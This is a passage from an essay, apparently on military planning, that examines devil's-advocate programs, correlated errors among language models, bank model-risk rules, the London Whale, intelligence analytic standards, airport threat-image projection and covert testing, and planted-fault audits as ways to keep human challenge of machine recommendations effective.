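People may reconsider a plan because a program attacks it, or just because something made them stop and think. Han and Martelaro (2026) could partly separate these causes in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*. They asked 45 design students, working alone, to redesign a city website where residents report potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, a third reviewed their own work without help. Another third read instructions for thinking about conflicts among the people the site would affect. The rest each received eight objections based on their own draft, in two rounds, from a deliberately adversarial program.

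| Average per student | Own review | Written instructions | Adversarial program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| New ideas added | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Students who used the program and students who received written instructions both edited more ideas and reconsidered more than students who reviewed their work unaided. The program did not reliably outperform the instructions on any measure in the table, but with 15 students in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage. The instructions seemed to make students cautious, since those students added fewer new ideas than students who worked unaided.

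The program's objections led to some useful repairs. One student wanted the site to merge duplicate reports automatically. The program objected that residents might feel the city had thrown their effort away, so the student kept the automatic merging but added each person's name to the existing report. However, students in all three conditions reported only modest changes in their design's direction, rating them slightly above 3 out of 7.

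The students could also mark parts of their design as closed to further objections, and 11 of the 15 who had the program did so. Some used this to protect their decision to use a chatbot or AI. The feature kept the second round focused on what the students were willing to reconsider, but it also let them exempt their main assumptions. Some said they felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested". Han and Martelaro warn that surviving made-up objections is no substitute for asking the people who would use the site. A commander could make the same mistake with a plan that had survived a program's objections.

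The largest of these improvements in decisions comes from a hiring experiment in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). It gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden profile with three candidates for a faculty job. Without software, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent) agreed on the right candidate. With a program that wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 did (56.5 percent), and the result was the same with a program that wrote to each member privately. Neither program was told which candidate was best.

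This gain shouldn't be credited to devil's advocacy. The program, which ran on GPT-5, could summarize the discussion when people were keeping track of many facts, prompt members who had gone quiet, and argue for an alternative when a group agreed too quickly. Nearly everyone received a summary and most people also saw a devil's advocate message, but no group received only one kind of help. To isolate the effect of devil's advocacy, the researchers would need to compare the full program with one that only summarized and prompted.

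Some results suggest that the other two functions mattered. A devil's advocate is supposed to delay agreement, but groups with the program wrote almost 60 percent more messages agreeing on a choice, after allowing for how much they talked. They were also much more likely to vote unanimously, which affects the main result because the researchers counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from winning over a last holdout, which a majority vote would not have required.

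The groups also began with an advantage, because each member's information pointed to a different candidate and so one of the three should have favored the right candidate. In the airline experiment, that kind of disagreement helped groups greatly without any software. Córdova and colleagues suggest testing groups that share a wrong preference. The brigade's staff will often be in that position, because they have all read the same ranking.

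Still, unlike most assigned challengers, the program argued for an alternative only when the discussion looked one-sided, so people didn't hear an objection to everything. Its timing could help them judge how well they had discussed the choice, but not whether the choice was right.

### Advocates that share the planner's mistakes

If an organization builds its planning system and its devil's advocate from similar language models, both may overlook the same flaw. The advocate will still object because it is instructed to, but it may raise problems with the fuel supply and the weather while sharing the planning system's assumption that the allied unit will stay.

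An advocate's overall accuracy is a poor guide to this danger. Suppose that 100 draft plans each contain a serious flaw, and the planning system finds and repairs 90 of them. The other ten reach the commander. An advocate that can also find 90 of the original 100 flaws will find about nine of the remaining ten if its misses are unrelated to the planning system's, but none if it misses the same ten.

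*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many pairs of language models and found that when both models were wrong, they often gave the same answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to over 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Models with shared characteristics had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models. The mistakes that better models still make may therefore be harder for another good model to catch.

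The problem persists in more recent tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same six of 46 hard science questions wrong. That sample is too small to measure the overlap well, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement between competing companies' models as proof that an answer is right.

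The legal test also gives some support for using models as devil's advocates. The best of the 15 models was wrong on 9.5 percent of the questions, but all 15 were wrong on only 1.6 percent, so some other model had the right answer for about five out of six of the best model's mistakes. Those answers would lose a vote, but an advocate only has to raise the right objection with someone who can check it. However, with 14 other models, a few will be right by luck, and the commander would have to pick their warning out of many mistaken ones.

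*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment with 348 people in which a small panel of AI advisers improved accuracy compared with a single adviser, but a larger panel brought no further gain. Possible reasons include errors shared among the advisers and the effort of reading so much advice.

It makes more sense to choose an advocate whose mistakes differ from the planning system's. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this overlap by taking the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and counting how often both give the same wrong answer. An organization could run this test on old plans whose flaws it now knows, and prefer the advocate with the lower score even if another is slightly more accurate overall.

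All this evidence on shared errors comes from questions with definite answers. Criticizing a plan is a different task, and a model told to look for flaws may find some that it missed while writing the plan. The experiments on devil's advocates can't show whether it would, because RiskComp was a simple statistical model, very unlike GPT-3.5, and no AI system had produced the options in the other experiments.

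Different information may help more than a different model. An officer who met the allied commander last week has information that neither program has. Chiang and colleagues similarly suggest telling the advocate what data the recommending system was trained on. In their experiment, this would have revealed that some defendants were missing from that data.

### How long people had to get used to it

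The software never tires of objecting, but its listeners may tire of it. None of the experiments lasted long enough to find out.

| Experiment | Participants | Time with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues, 2024 | 350 people in 120 groups | Eight cases in one session |
| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | 48 people in 12 groups | One 20-minute discussion |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | 96 people in 24 groups | One 20-minute discussion |
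| Han and Martelaro, 2026 | 45 students working alone | About 15 minutes of a 90-minute session |
| Córdova and colleagues, 2026 | 414 people in 138 groups | One chat of at least five minutes |

Nobody measured habituation, which is when people respond less to the same kind of message over time. The longest series had eight decisions, about a month's worth for a brigade that makes 100 a year. Chiang's researchers could have compared the first defendants with the last, but reported only averages across all eight.

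The few signs of habituation come from participants' remarks. A senior in the 2025 Korean experiment found the software useful at first but within 20 minutes "kind of tended to ignore it". *It makes you think* (2025) studied short AI-written critiques that appear alongside an AI system's suggestions. One participant expected to ignore any critique that gave them nothing to do, because they were used to ignoring warning text, a habit that doctors who override drug alerts have had years to form. Others said their attitude would depend on how much time they had.

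The ease of generating objections could make this worse. A staff hears perhaps one prepared objection to each plan from a human advocate, whose time is limited, but a program can easily write thirty, and an organization that wants to look thorough has little reason to limit the number. The commander may never reach the one important objection, about the allied unit, if the rest concern fuel, weather and radio batteries.

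Córdova and colleagues worry about the opposite reaction, that groups will come to rely on the program and lose the ability to run a good discussion without it. Staff who expect software to raise objections may stop looking for them themselves.

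## Giving challengers power and requiring an answer

Software can produce any number of objections, but nobody has to respond to them. The planners at Central Command didn't have to respond to their red team either, so they could agree with it without acting on what it said. Some organizations have tried to fix this with rules that give challengers power over what happens next, or that require anyone who rejects an objection to explain why.

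Bank regulators have given challengers the most power. Bank staff are in much the same position as the brigade, because they too have to question usually reliable machines year after year.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use quantitative models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default or how much a portfolio could lose in a day. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7, on the risk that a model is wrong or that people misuse it. Its guiding principle is *effective challenge*. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), a version of the guidance for banks the FDIC supervises, defines this as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes.

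The regulators thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have better incentives if they are separate from the people who build the model and if the bank's pay and culture reward criticism. To be competent, they need technical skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. Their influence comes from explicit authority, their standing in the bank and support from senior managers. The brigade's staff officer, with ten minutes, no access to the data and another full-time job, has little of any of the three.

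Incentives and competence mainly affect whether a challenger produces a strong objection (*s*), while influence affects whether the objection reaches the people in charge (*r*) and whether they act on it (*w*). A bank that hires highly skilled reviewers but gives them no authority improves only *s*.

Under the 2011 guidance, if reviewers found significant deficiencies in a model, the bank was supposed to stop using it or restrict it tightly until the deficiencies were fixed. Control staff were to have the authority to impose such limits. Banks were also to review each model at least once a year and have their internal auditors check that real challenge was taking place.

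Regulators suggested judging influence by "a pattern of actual instances" in which reviewers' work had led to appropriate changes. This resembles the test for a ritualized challenge and has the same weakness, since a good team that reviews sound models may prompt few changes. A team that has to prove its influence may also demand trivial changes.

The FDIC also wanted banks to track *overrides*, when staff ignore or change a model's output. If overrides are frequent, or consistently improve on the model's output, the model probably needs revision. The brigade would similarly record every time the commander departs from the system's first choice, and what happened afterward.

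The regulators welcomed questions from people who use a model every day, but warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. This problem soon proved expensive for JPMorgan Chase.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. One of its London traders had taken positions so large that the press called him the London Whale. Two 2013 reports explain how the bank approved the model that made these positions look safer, one by the bank's management task force and the other, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, by a US Senate investigations subcommittee.

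The model calculated *value at risk*, or VaR, the amount that losses should exceed on only about one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the investment office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million. Senior executives temporarily raised the limit to $140 million while the office waited for approval of a new model, which the office expected to produce a lower VaR. The bank approved the model at the end of the month, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. This brought the bank back under its limit without anyone reducing the risk.

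JPMorgan had a separate Model Review Group, the kind of structure that regulators wanted. But according to the task force, the model's developer had never built a VaR model before, did not get the help he asked for, and reported to the trading side of the office. His model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand. The reviewers noticed this weakness but approved the model with a plan to automate the process. The office did not carry out the plan in time.

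They also did little *back-testing*, or comparing a model's past estimates with what actually happened, and used only some of the trading days in a two-month period. The office lacked the data for a longer test, but even two full months can reveal a large error. Losses should exceed a correct VaR on about two of 40 trading days. If the VaR is half what it should be and daily results follow a normal curve, losses should exceed it on about eight.

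One of the spreadsheets did contain an error of roughly that size. A formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of by their average. The sum is twice the average, so the result was half what the developer intended, which made the market look calmer than it was. The bank withdrew the model in May and corrected the office's reported average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

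All three of the regulators' conditions were poorly met. The office wanted a lower number, the developer lacked experience, and the reviewers did not test the model thoroughly. The failure of influence was the most revealing. The reviewers hadn't found the faulty formula, but they knew the manual process was prone to errors, and the trading office still got its approval. The task force found that the office had pressed for a quick decision, and it found some evidence that the reviewers had sped up and become more willing to overlook flaws.

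The traders' side had sincerely challenged the old model, which it thought overstated the risk. Nobody there had much reason to challenge the new one. Regulators had warned about this bias less than ten months earlier, and it shows that authentic dissent can be self-serving.

A tougher review might not have prevented the losses. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, and these did not stop the trading. A correct VaR might have produced more breaches without changing anything. The case also does not test whether SR 11-7 works, because the bank did not follow its recommendations. It does show that an independent review group can find a real weakness and still give way when a powerful office is in a hurry.

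### What replaced the guidance in 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. They kept effective challenge and similar criteria for challengers, who should have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change.

However, much of what made the idea enforceable is gone. Regulators will no longer criticize a bank just for departing from the guidance, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The new text does not call for a review at least once a year, for tracking overrides, or for judging influence by a pattern of actual changes. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They argue that banks differ and should match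 their controls to their risks. This is reasonable, since a full review of a trivial model wastes experts' time. But examiners are now less likely to criticize a bank that lets its reviewers lose influence.

The guidance still covers traditional models and AI, except for generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It excludes both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must decide for themselves how to control these systems. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, the regulators planned to ask for public comments on AI models, including both excluded kinds.

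A program that scores loan applications may therefore be covered, while a language model that drafts a list of options for a bank's executives is not. The brigade's planning system would also be excluded if a bank owned it. A practical reason for caution is that a bank can't back-test a plan that nobody carried out, whereas it can compare a predicted default rate with actual defaults.

### Alternatives in American intelligence reports

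American intelligence agencies rely less on giving challengers the power to stop something than on rules about what analysts must write. The *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* required the new director of national intelligence to ensure that agencies conduct alternative analysis, also called red-team analysis, "as appropriate", which leaves the agencies a lot of discretion.

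Congress also required the director to appoint someone to review finished intelligence reports. The U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* bars the reviewer from helping to produce any of these reports, which provides the separation that bank regulators wanted. The reviewer checks whether analysts included alternatives where appropriate, and must survey intelligence staff about objectivity every year. But reviewing finished reports can only improve later ones, whereas a bank's reviewers can restrict a model before anyone relies on it.

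The director's office set out the detailed rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015, since slightly amended), says that analysts should identify and assess plausible alternative explanations, especially when the uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would have serious consequences. They should also name *indicators*, observations that would make an alternative more or less likely. For the valley, an analyst might write that the allied unit will probably hold the pass, but that if it starts moving its fuel to the rear, it could be about to leave.

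Gerber credits the directive's 2015 revision with requiring analysts to document why they set alternatives aside, but the revision doesn't explicitly require this. A proper assessment of an alternative will usually show why it seems less likely, but an analyst could instead give it one paragraph and a low probability and move on. The directive also binds only analysts, so a president who reads about an alternative doesn't have to respond to it.

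Her own proposal for military planning is stronger. Planners would have to present a red team's findings to the commander and record their reasons if they set them aside. Presenting the findings would raise *r*, and having to give reasons might raise *w*. At Central Command, someone would at least have had to write down why there was no second plan in case the Afghan army collapsed.

It would be better still if the commander gave the reasons. The planners are defending their own work, and a commander who sees only their reply may never think about the objection independently. Gerber also wants planners to recheck their main assumptions whenever they update a plan, and when forecasts suggest an assumption may no longer hold. For example, if forecasters sharply lowered their estimate of an ally's reliability, the planners would have to recheck what they had assumed about that ally.

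### Reasonable challenge in Britain

Britain has put more emphasis on how people treat challengers. After the Iraq Inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *The Good Operation* (2018) included a one-page guide to "reasonable challenge". The ministry tells people who receive a challenge to consider it seriously and, if they don't accept it, to explain why, with evidence where necessary. They should never sideline the challenger, even afterward, or expect them to have a solution ready.

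This is sensible advice, and protecting challengers after the meeting matters as much as letting them speak. However, the guide does not require a written explanation or assign anyone to check for one. It recommends a private conversation or a "gently probing" email over a confrontation in a large meeting. A minister may well listen more openly in private, but then nobody else learns of the objection. If the decision stays the same, the challenger should accept it.

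In 2016 Sir John Chilcot, who led the Iraq inquiry, urged officials to "take their courage in both hands" and spoke of a duty to challenge (Foster, 2016, *Iraq inquiry chair Sir John Chilcot calls on senior civil servants*). But that duty puts the burden on the person with less power and does not oblige the minister to do anything.

Britain already has a system of *ministerial directions*. If a department's top civil servant thinks a minister's spending plan is improper or poor value, they can ask for a written order to go ahead. The minister can always give the order but has to sign it. The Better Government Initiative, a group of former senior officials, made the more practical proposal of extending this system to cases where ministers broke the government's own rules on making decisions, such as by failing to consult colleagues. Foster reports that the head of the civil service rejected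 a related call to let officials tell Parliament when this happened.

The government thought its newer procedures were enough. In a reply published by PACAC (2018), a parliamentary committee, the government said it was inconceivable that Britain could now plan to send troops into combat without a challenging discussion in the National Security Council. Departments would have stress-tested the papers, and officials would formally minute the decision. These are improvements on the informal meetings that Chilcot criticized, but minutes can't show that the discussion could have changed the decision.

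### When replies become boilerplate

One objection to written replies is that people will soon reuse them. A commander could answer every warning about the allies with "Risk noted; partner forces assessed as reliable." Because most plans are sound, this reply would rarely cause trouble, and written replies would become another example of decoupling. To guard against this danger in American intelligence, ODNI tells analysts to avoid "boilerplate language" when they explain why a judgment has changed or stayed the same.

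A useful reply should be specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong. For example, a commander might reply, "Our liaison officer saw the allied unit unloading a week's supplies this morning, and we will halt at the bridge if he loses contact." The staff can check this claim, and they know what would change the commander's mind. The reply also couldn't be reused to answer an unrelated objection, such as one about the weather.

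The reply also has to come before the decision. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of experiments by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that people were most self-critical when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify it to an audience whose views they didn't know. People who had already committed themselves were more likely to look for ways to defend their position. A commander who writes the reply after issuing the order will therefore probably use it to defend the order.

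Outsiders could discourage boilerplate by reading a random sample of the replies. If a brigade writes 100 replies a year and 40 are empty, a sample of ten has a better than 99 percent chance of including at least one empty reply. A small sample can therefore detect a widespread problem, but it is much worse at finding the replies that matter most. If three of the 100 plans are seriously flawed, a sample of ten has only a 27 percent chance of including a reply about any of them.

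The readers also need to agree on what counts as a good reply. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, van Gelder (2019) questions whether the American method for scoring intelligence reports is reliable (different raters give similar scores) and valid (the scores reflect quality). Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues tested reliability that year in *Better Together*. Fifteen people used criteria based on Directive 203 to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual raters agreed poorly, but averages across several raters were much more consistent, and the researchers recommended at least three raters for each report. Reliable sampling would therefore take more than one inspector.

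The staff would learn more about the quality of replies by comparing them with later events. Even if the operation went well, they can check whether the allied unit stayed at the pass, which is a better test of the reply than the plan's success. If every objection and reply includes one such fact, the brigade will have about 100 comparisons after a year. It could then see whether the commander trusts allies too much in general. Challengers might choose facts that are easy to predict, so someone would also have to check that the facts matter to the plan.

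A power to delay works differently because the officer can hold up the order until the commander answers properly, so a stock reply no longer saves any time. A brigade could not tolerate unlimited delays, but a limited number could also make the officer's judgment more informative, because the officer would have to choose which plans to delay.

The earlier officer who was free to stay silent objected to 60 percent of flawed plans and 10 percent of sound ones. If this officer used delays at the same rates, he or she would delay about 11 or 12 of every 100 plans, nearly two of which would have a serious flaw. At six hours each, the delays would total about 69 hours a year. They would be worthwhile if most plans can wait six hours, but a terrible mistake if waiting gives the enemy time to reach the pass. An allowance of twelve delays a year would permit this pattern, although an officer who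 had used them all by October could not delay a dangerous plan in November.

There is little direct evidence that any of these rules improves decisions. The regulators' texts and Directive 203 set standards without measuring results, and Gerber's proposal is untested. The closest evidence from banks is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), by the finance researchers Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli. They measured the strength of risk management at American bank holding companies, partly by comparing the chief risk officer's pay with that of other executives. Companies with stronger risk management before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. This fits the idea that challengers need influence, but cautious banks may simply be more likely both to pay their risk officers well and to make safer loans. Risk management also involves far more than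 questioning models.

### What the commander would have to do

The officer who argues against the night march in the valley should first get access to the planning system's data and enough time to use it. Someone other than the chief planner should write the officer's performance review, so that the officer's career isn't controlled by the person whose work they criticize.

The officer would then put the strongest objection in writing, with a fact the staff could check. The commander would accept the objection, reject it or change the plan, and give a reason before issuing the order. If the reason had no substance, the officer could use one of the year's delays. The commander could override the delay but would have to sign for it, as a British minister does. The commander would still make the decision, which an army will insist on, but would be less likely to ignore the objection by accident.

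Sometimes a decision can't wait. If the troops beyond the valley will run out of ammunition by dawn, a six-hour delay could do more harm than the flaw. In a milder version of this problem, the Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may have an urgent business need to use a model before anyone has validated it. The bank should then explain the model's limitations to the people involved and consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

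The commander could do the same by hearing the objection in one sentence, giving a one-sentence answer that somebody records, and adding a safeguard. For example, the column might march on time but stop before the pass until the allied unit confirms its position. A fuller reply could wait until the next day, but the short answer should be recorded right away, because by then everyone will know whether the allies stayed, and the commander's memory of the reasons will have changed to fit the result.

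An exception for emergencies can easily become the usual practice. JPMorgan's investment office was in a hurry mainly because it had broken a limit, and it could have reduced its positions instead of rushing. Someone other than the planners should therefore decide whether a plan is too urgent to challenge. Headquarters should also count how often commanders use the exception, because if they use it for 80 plans out of 100, most of the brigade's plans skip the challenge procedure.

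Nobody can reply in writing to every challenge when a staff approves strikes minutes apart. Banks have the same problem with loans, so they challenge the model that scores the applications instead of each application. A brigade could have its officer challenge an assumption that many plans share, and require the commander to answer once and renew the answer every week. The planning system could then propose routes that depend on the allied unit only on days when someone had confirmed that the unit was still there.

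## Planted errors, independent first judgments and measures of influence

A brigade could follow all these rules for years and still not know whether its officer would notice a bad plan. Serious flaws are rare, and nobody counts the ones that everyone misses. Airports have the same problem, since a screener may never see a real bomb. They deal with it by showing screeners fake ones.

### Fake bombs in real bags

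*Threat image projection* software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. It is a well-studied use of *planted errors*, which are faults deliberately added to normal work to measure whether reviewers catch them. The principle is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales cite a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors. US aviation officials hoped the software would make screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

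The software typically adds a fake weapon to the images of between 1 and 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the weapon was fake. If it was, the fake disappears and the screener examines the bag again. If it wasn't, staff search the bag. A screener who misses a fake also finds out at once.

The fakes make threats less rare, which should reduce the prevalence effect, and they give each screener a score. In the European Union, screeners who score too low must take extra training. Some airports also reward or penalize screeners according to their scores.

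In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested how far screeners' scores on planted fake images can be trusted. They used four years of results from one European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million fakes. Fakes vary in difficulty, so a screener can score well by being shown easy ones. The researchers found that about 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was luck.

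That is good enough for comparing groups, but testing experts recommend at least 0.8, and ideally 0.9, when a score affects someone's job. Reaching 0.9 required 357 fakes per person in the first half-year and 728 in the last. No screener saw that many in the last half-year. The number rose because average scores had climbed close to the maximum, which made good and very good screeners hard to tell apart. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognize the fakes.

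The airport also sent people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79 percent of the items. A screener whose score on the planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent better odds of finding a real item. The scores are therefore useful, but they overstate how well screeners detect real items, because screeners found a larger share of the planted images. Everyone in the study worked with planted images, so the study can't show whether the images make screeners better at the job.

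### Covert tests of American airports

In a *covert test*, someone posing as a passenger tries to get a weapon or a simulated bomb through the checkpoint. This tests the whole checkpoint, including scanners and searches, while planted images test only the person at the X-ray screen.

Auditors from the Department of Homeland Security ran such tests in 2015. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported leaked results showing that Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. Even with only 70 tests, the 95 percent interval for the failure rate runs from about 88 to 99 percent, if they were a fair sample.

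John Roth, the department's inspector general, testified to Congress that November (*TSA*, 2015). He could not discuss the classified figures, but he said the auditors had no special training, got consistent results across all eight airports, and found "layers of security simply missing". Equipment and procedures had failed as well as people.

The secretary of homeland security summoned TSA's leaders within 24 hours of the preliminary results, and changes to training and operations followed. Yet International Airport Review, citing a source quoted by ABC News, reported a failure rate of around 80 percent in a later round of tests. Leaked figures from two rounds are a poor basis for measuring progress, since the tests may have differed. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) still called the problems its tests revealed "persistent and troubling".

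Testers depend on others to fix the weaknesses they find. In 2008, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that TSA had no systematic process for considering its testers' recommendations or recording why it accepted or rejected them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) found that TSA did not track whether airports carried out recommendations from one of TSA's main testing programs.

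TSA had by then set up a process for fixing weaknesses that affected the whole system. Its testers submitted nine, but TSA had formally resolved none of them by September 2018, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*. In some cases, TSA took up to seven months to decide which office should start work. In 2019 it adopted a rule that someone must take charge of each weakness within 60 days. GAO then marked its recommendation on deadlines as implemented, although putting someone in charge of a weakness doesn't by itself fix it.

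More recently, in November 2025, the inspector general issued another report on covert tests, and the department restricted one key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that TSA had not formally responded by late March 2026. The former secretary, Kristi Noem, had told Congress that TSA had already carried out all the recommendations, but the inspector general said he had received no evidence of this.

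Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* argues that a test people ignore can be far worse than no test. That is too strong for the 2015 tests, which at least caused alarm, but it fits tests with falsely reassuring results, which TSA also had. Screeners did better at the checkpoint when the testers were local staff than when they came from headquarters, and GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* (2019) describes likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint while they took place. At another, a screener said that staff often recognized a test because the testers always used the same bag. TSA was reporting the local results to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of performance.

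The leak was more direct in an earlier round, when TSA officials sent field staff the inspector general's testing methods and a description of one tester, according to Defense Daily. TSA later stopped relying on these local results for national figures. In 2020 it introduced a program with specially trained teams and standard test items.

### Forty planted faults

If an army headquarters receives 1,000 machine recommendations a year and ten are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99 percent of the time. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a reviewer examined the recommendations carefully.

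Headquarters now adds 40 recommendations with planted faults. If the reviewer catches 28, the detection rate is 70 percent. With only 40 planted faults, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 55 to 82 percent. Headquarters can be fairly confident that the reviewer is really checking the recommendations but missing some faults. If the planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones, the reviewer misses about three of the ten real faults each year.

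Forty plants are too few to reveal a gradual decline. If the reviewer catches 24 the next year, the rate has fallen by ten percentage points, but the margin of error on the difference is about 21 points. To estimate a single year's rate to within five points, headquarters would need about 320 plants, which would add almost a third to the reviewer's work.

They are also too few for judging individuals. Buser and colleagues confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes with the number of plants:

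new reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the old reliability and *k* is the new number of plants divided by the old number. If 100 plants give a reliability of 0.7, 40 give about 0.48. If four officers split the 40 equally, with 10 each, the reliability of each officer's score is about 0.19, so most of the difference between their scores is luck. These figures come from baggage screening and may not carry over to plans, but they are a good reason to use the results to judge the review procedure and to keep the results out of individual performance reports.

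Headquarters also has to count false objections, or a reviewer who objects to everything will get the best score. The table is based on the assumption that reviewers catch real faults at the same rate as planted ones.

| Reviewer | Planted faults caught, of 40 | Sound recommendations objected to, of 990 | Share of objections to the 1,000 real recommendations that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | No objections |
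| Selective | 28 | 50 | 12% |
| Suspicious | 34 | 297 | 3% |
| Objects to everything | 40 | 990 | 1% |

The suspicious reviewer catches more faults than the selective one but is worse at telling faulty recommendations from sound ones, with a sensitivity (d') of about 1.6 compared with 2.2. Headquarters might still prefer the suspicious reviewer if a missed fault would be disastrous, as long as people still take the reviewer's objections seriously after hundreds of needless ones.

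False objections are hard to count. Buser's team couldn't count them because the airport's system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. Similarly, an objection to a sound plan may be worthwhile if it improves the plan. One solution is to plant some recommendations that several experts have already found sound, and count the objections to those.

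### What can go wrong with plants

Reviewers may learn to recognize planted errors. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from their own airport. They judged that 34 percent either had a visible defect, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners who look for such signs could score very well on planted images and still miss a real bomb.

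In a follow-up with 83 screeners, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger found that weapons lying at an odd angle to everything else in the image were easier to spot. But they estimated that removing this defect would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent.

Planted faults in plans would probably be more obvious than real ones. Headquarters could easily lower a bridge's weight limit so that the vehicles are too heavy for it, but evidence that an ally is about to leave would be much harder to plant, because it would have to be scattered convincingly through several intelligence reports. Officers could become very good at finding simple faults without getting better at finding subtle ones. Headquarters could reduce this problem by disguising old plans whose flaws came to light later,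 though it would have to retire each one after use.

Planted errors can also create false confidence. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the software tells them it contains no planted image. In the brigade, an officer who raises a doubt and learns that the problem wasn't planted might drop a warning about a real flaw. The officer should therefore be told that the doubt is now a matter for the commander.

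Staff who discover that headquarters has given them false plans may also start to doubt its genuine orders, and they will resent the trick more if it affects their careers. The airport's screeners knew the system was monitoring them. Telling staff in advance that some plans will be false should reduce resentment without revealing which ones.

The most serious danger is that troops carry out a planted fault. A fake bomb on a screen can't hurt anyone, but a false bridge limit could send a column into a river. Before a plan goes any further, someone therefore has to remove every planted fault that the reviewer missed. If reviewers miss 12 a year and the removal procedure fails once in 100 times, a planted fault will reach a live operation about once every eight years. Headquarters could require two people to check every approved plan against a list of planted faults, and it should never plant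 any in an urgent plan.

Using planted errors only in exercises would be safer, but people behave differently when they know they are being tested. The radiologists missed far fewer cancers in a test session than in the clinic. A brigade might reasonably accept that bias for its most dangerous plans, testing them only in exercises, and plant errors in live work only when it is routine, such as supply schedules, where a mistake would do little harm.

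### Deciding before the machine does

Planted errors measure whether a reviewer notices faults in the machine's proposal. Another method is to have people think about the problem before they see the proposal. Researchers call this a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a system so that people must think before they can accept its answer.

The best-known experiment is *To Trust or to Think*, which Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos published in 2021. They asked 199 people to choose which ingredients to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received the suggestion and an explanation straight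 away. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy hard thinking also benefited more from the designs than people who don't.

Answering first also has a drawback, because people become attached to their answers. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. If a planning system is right 97 times in 100, sticking to first answers indiscriminately would do more harm than good.

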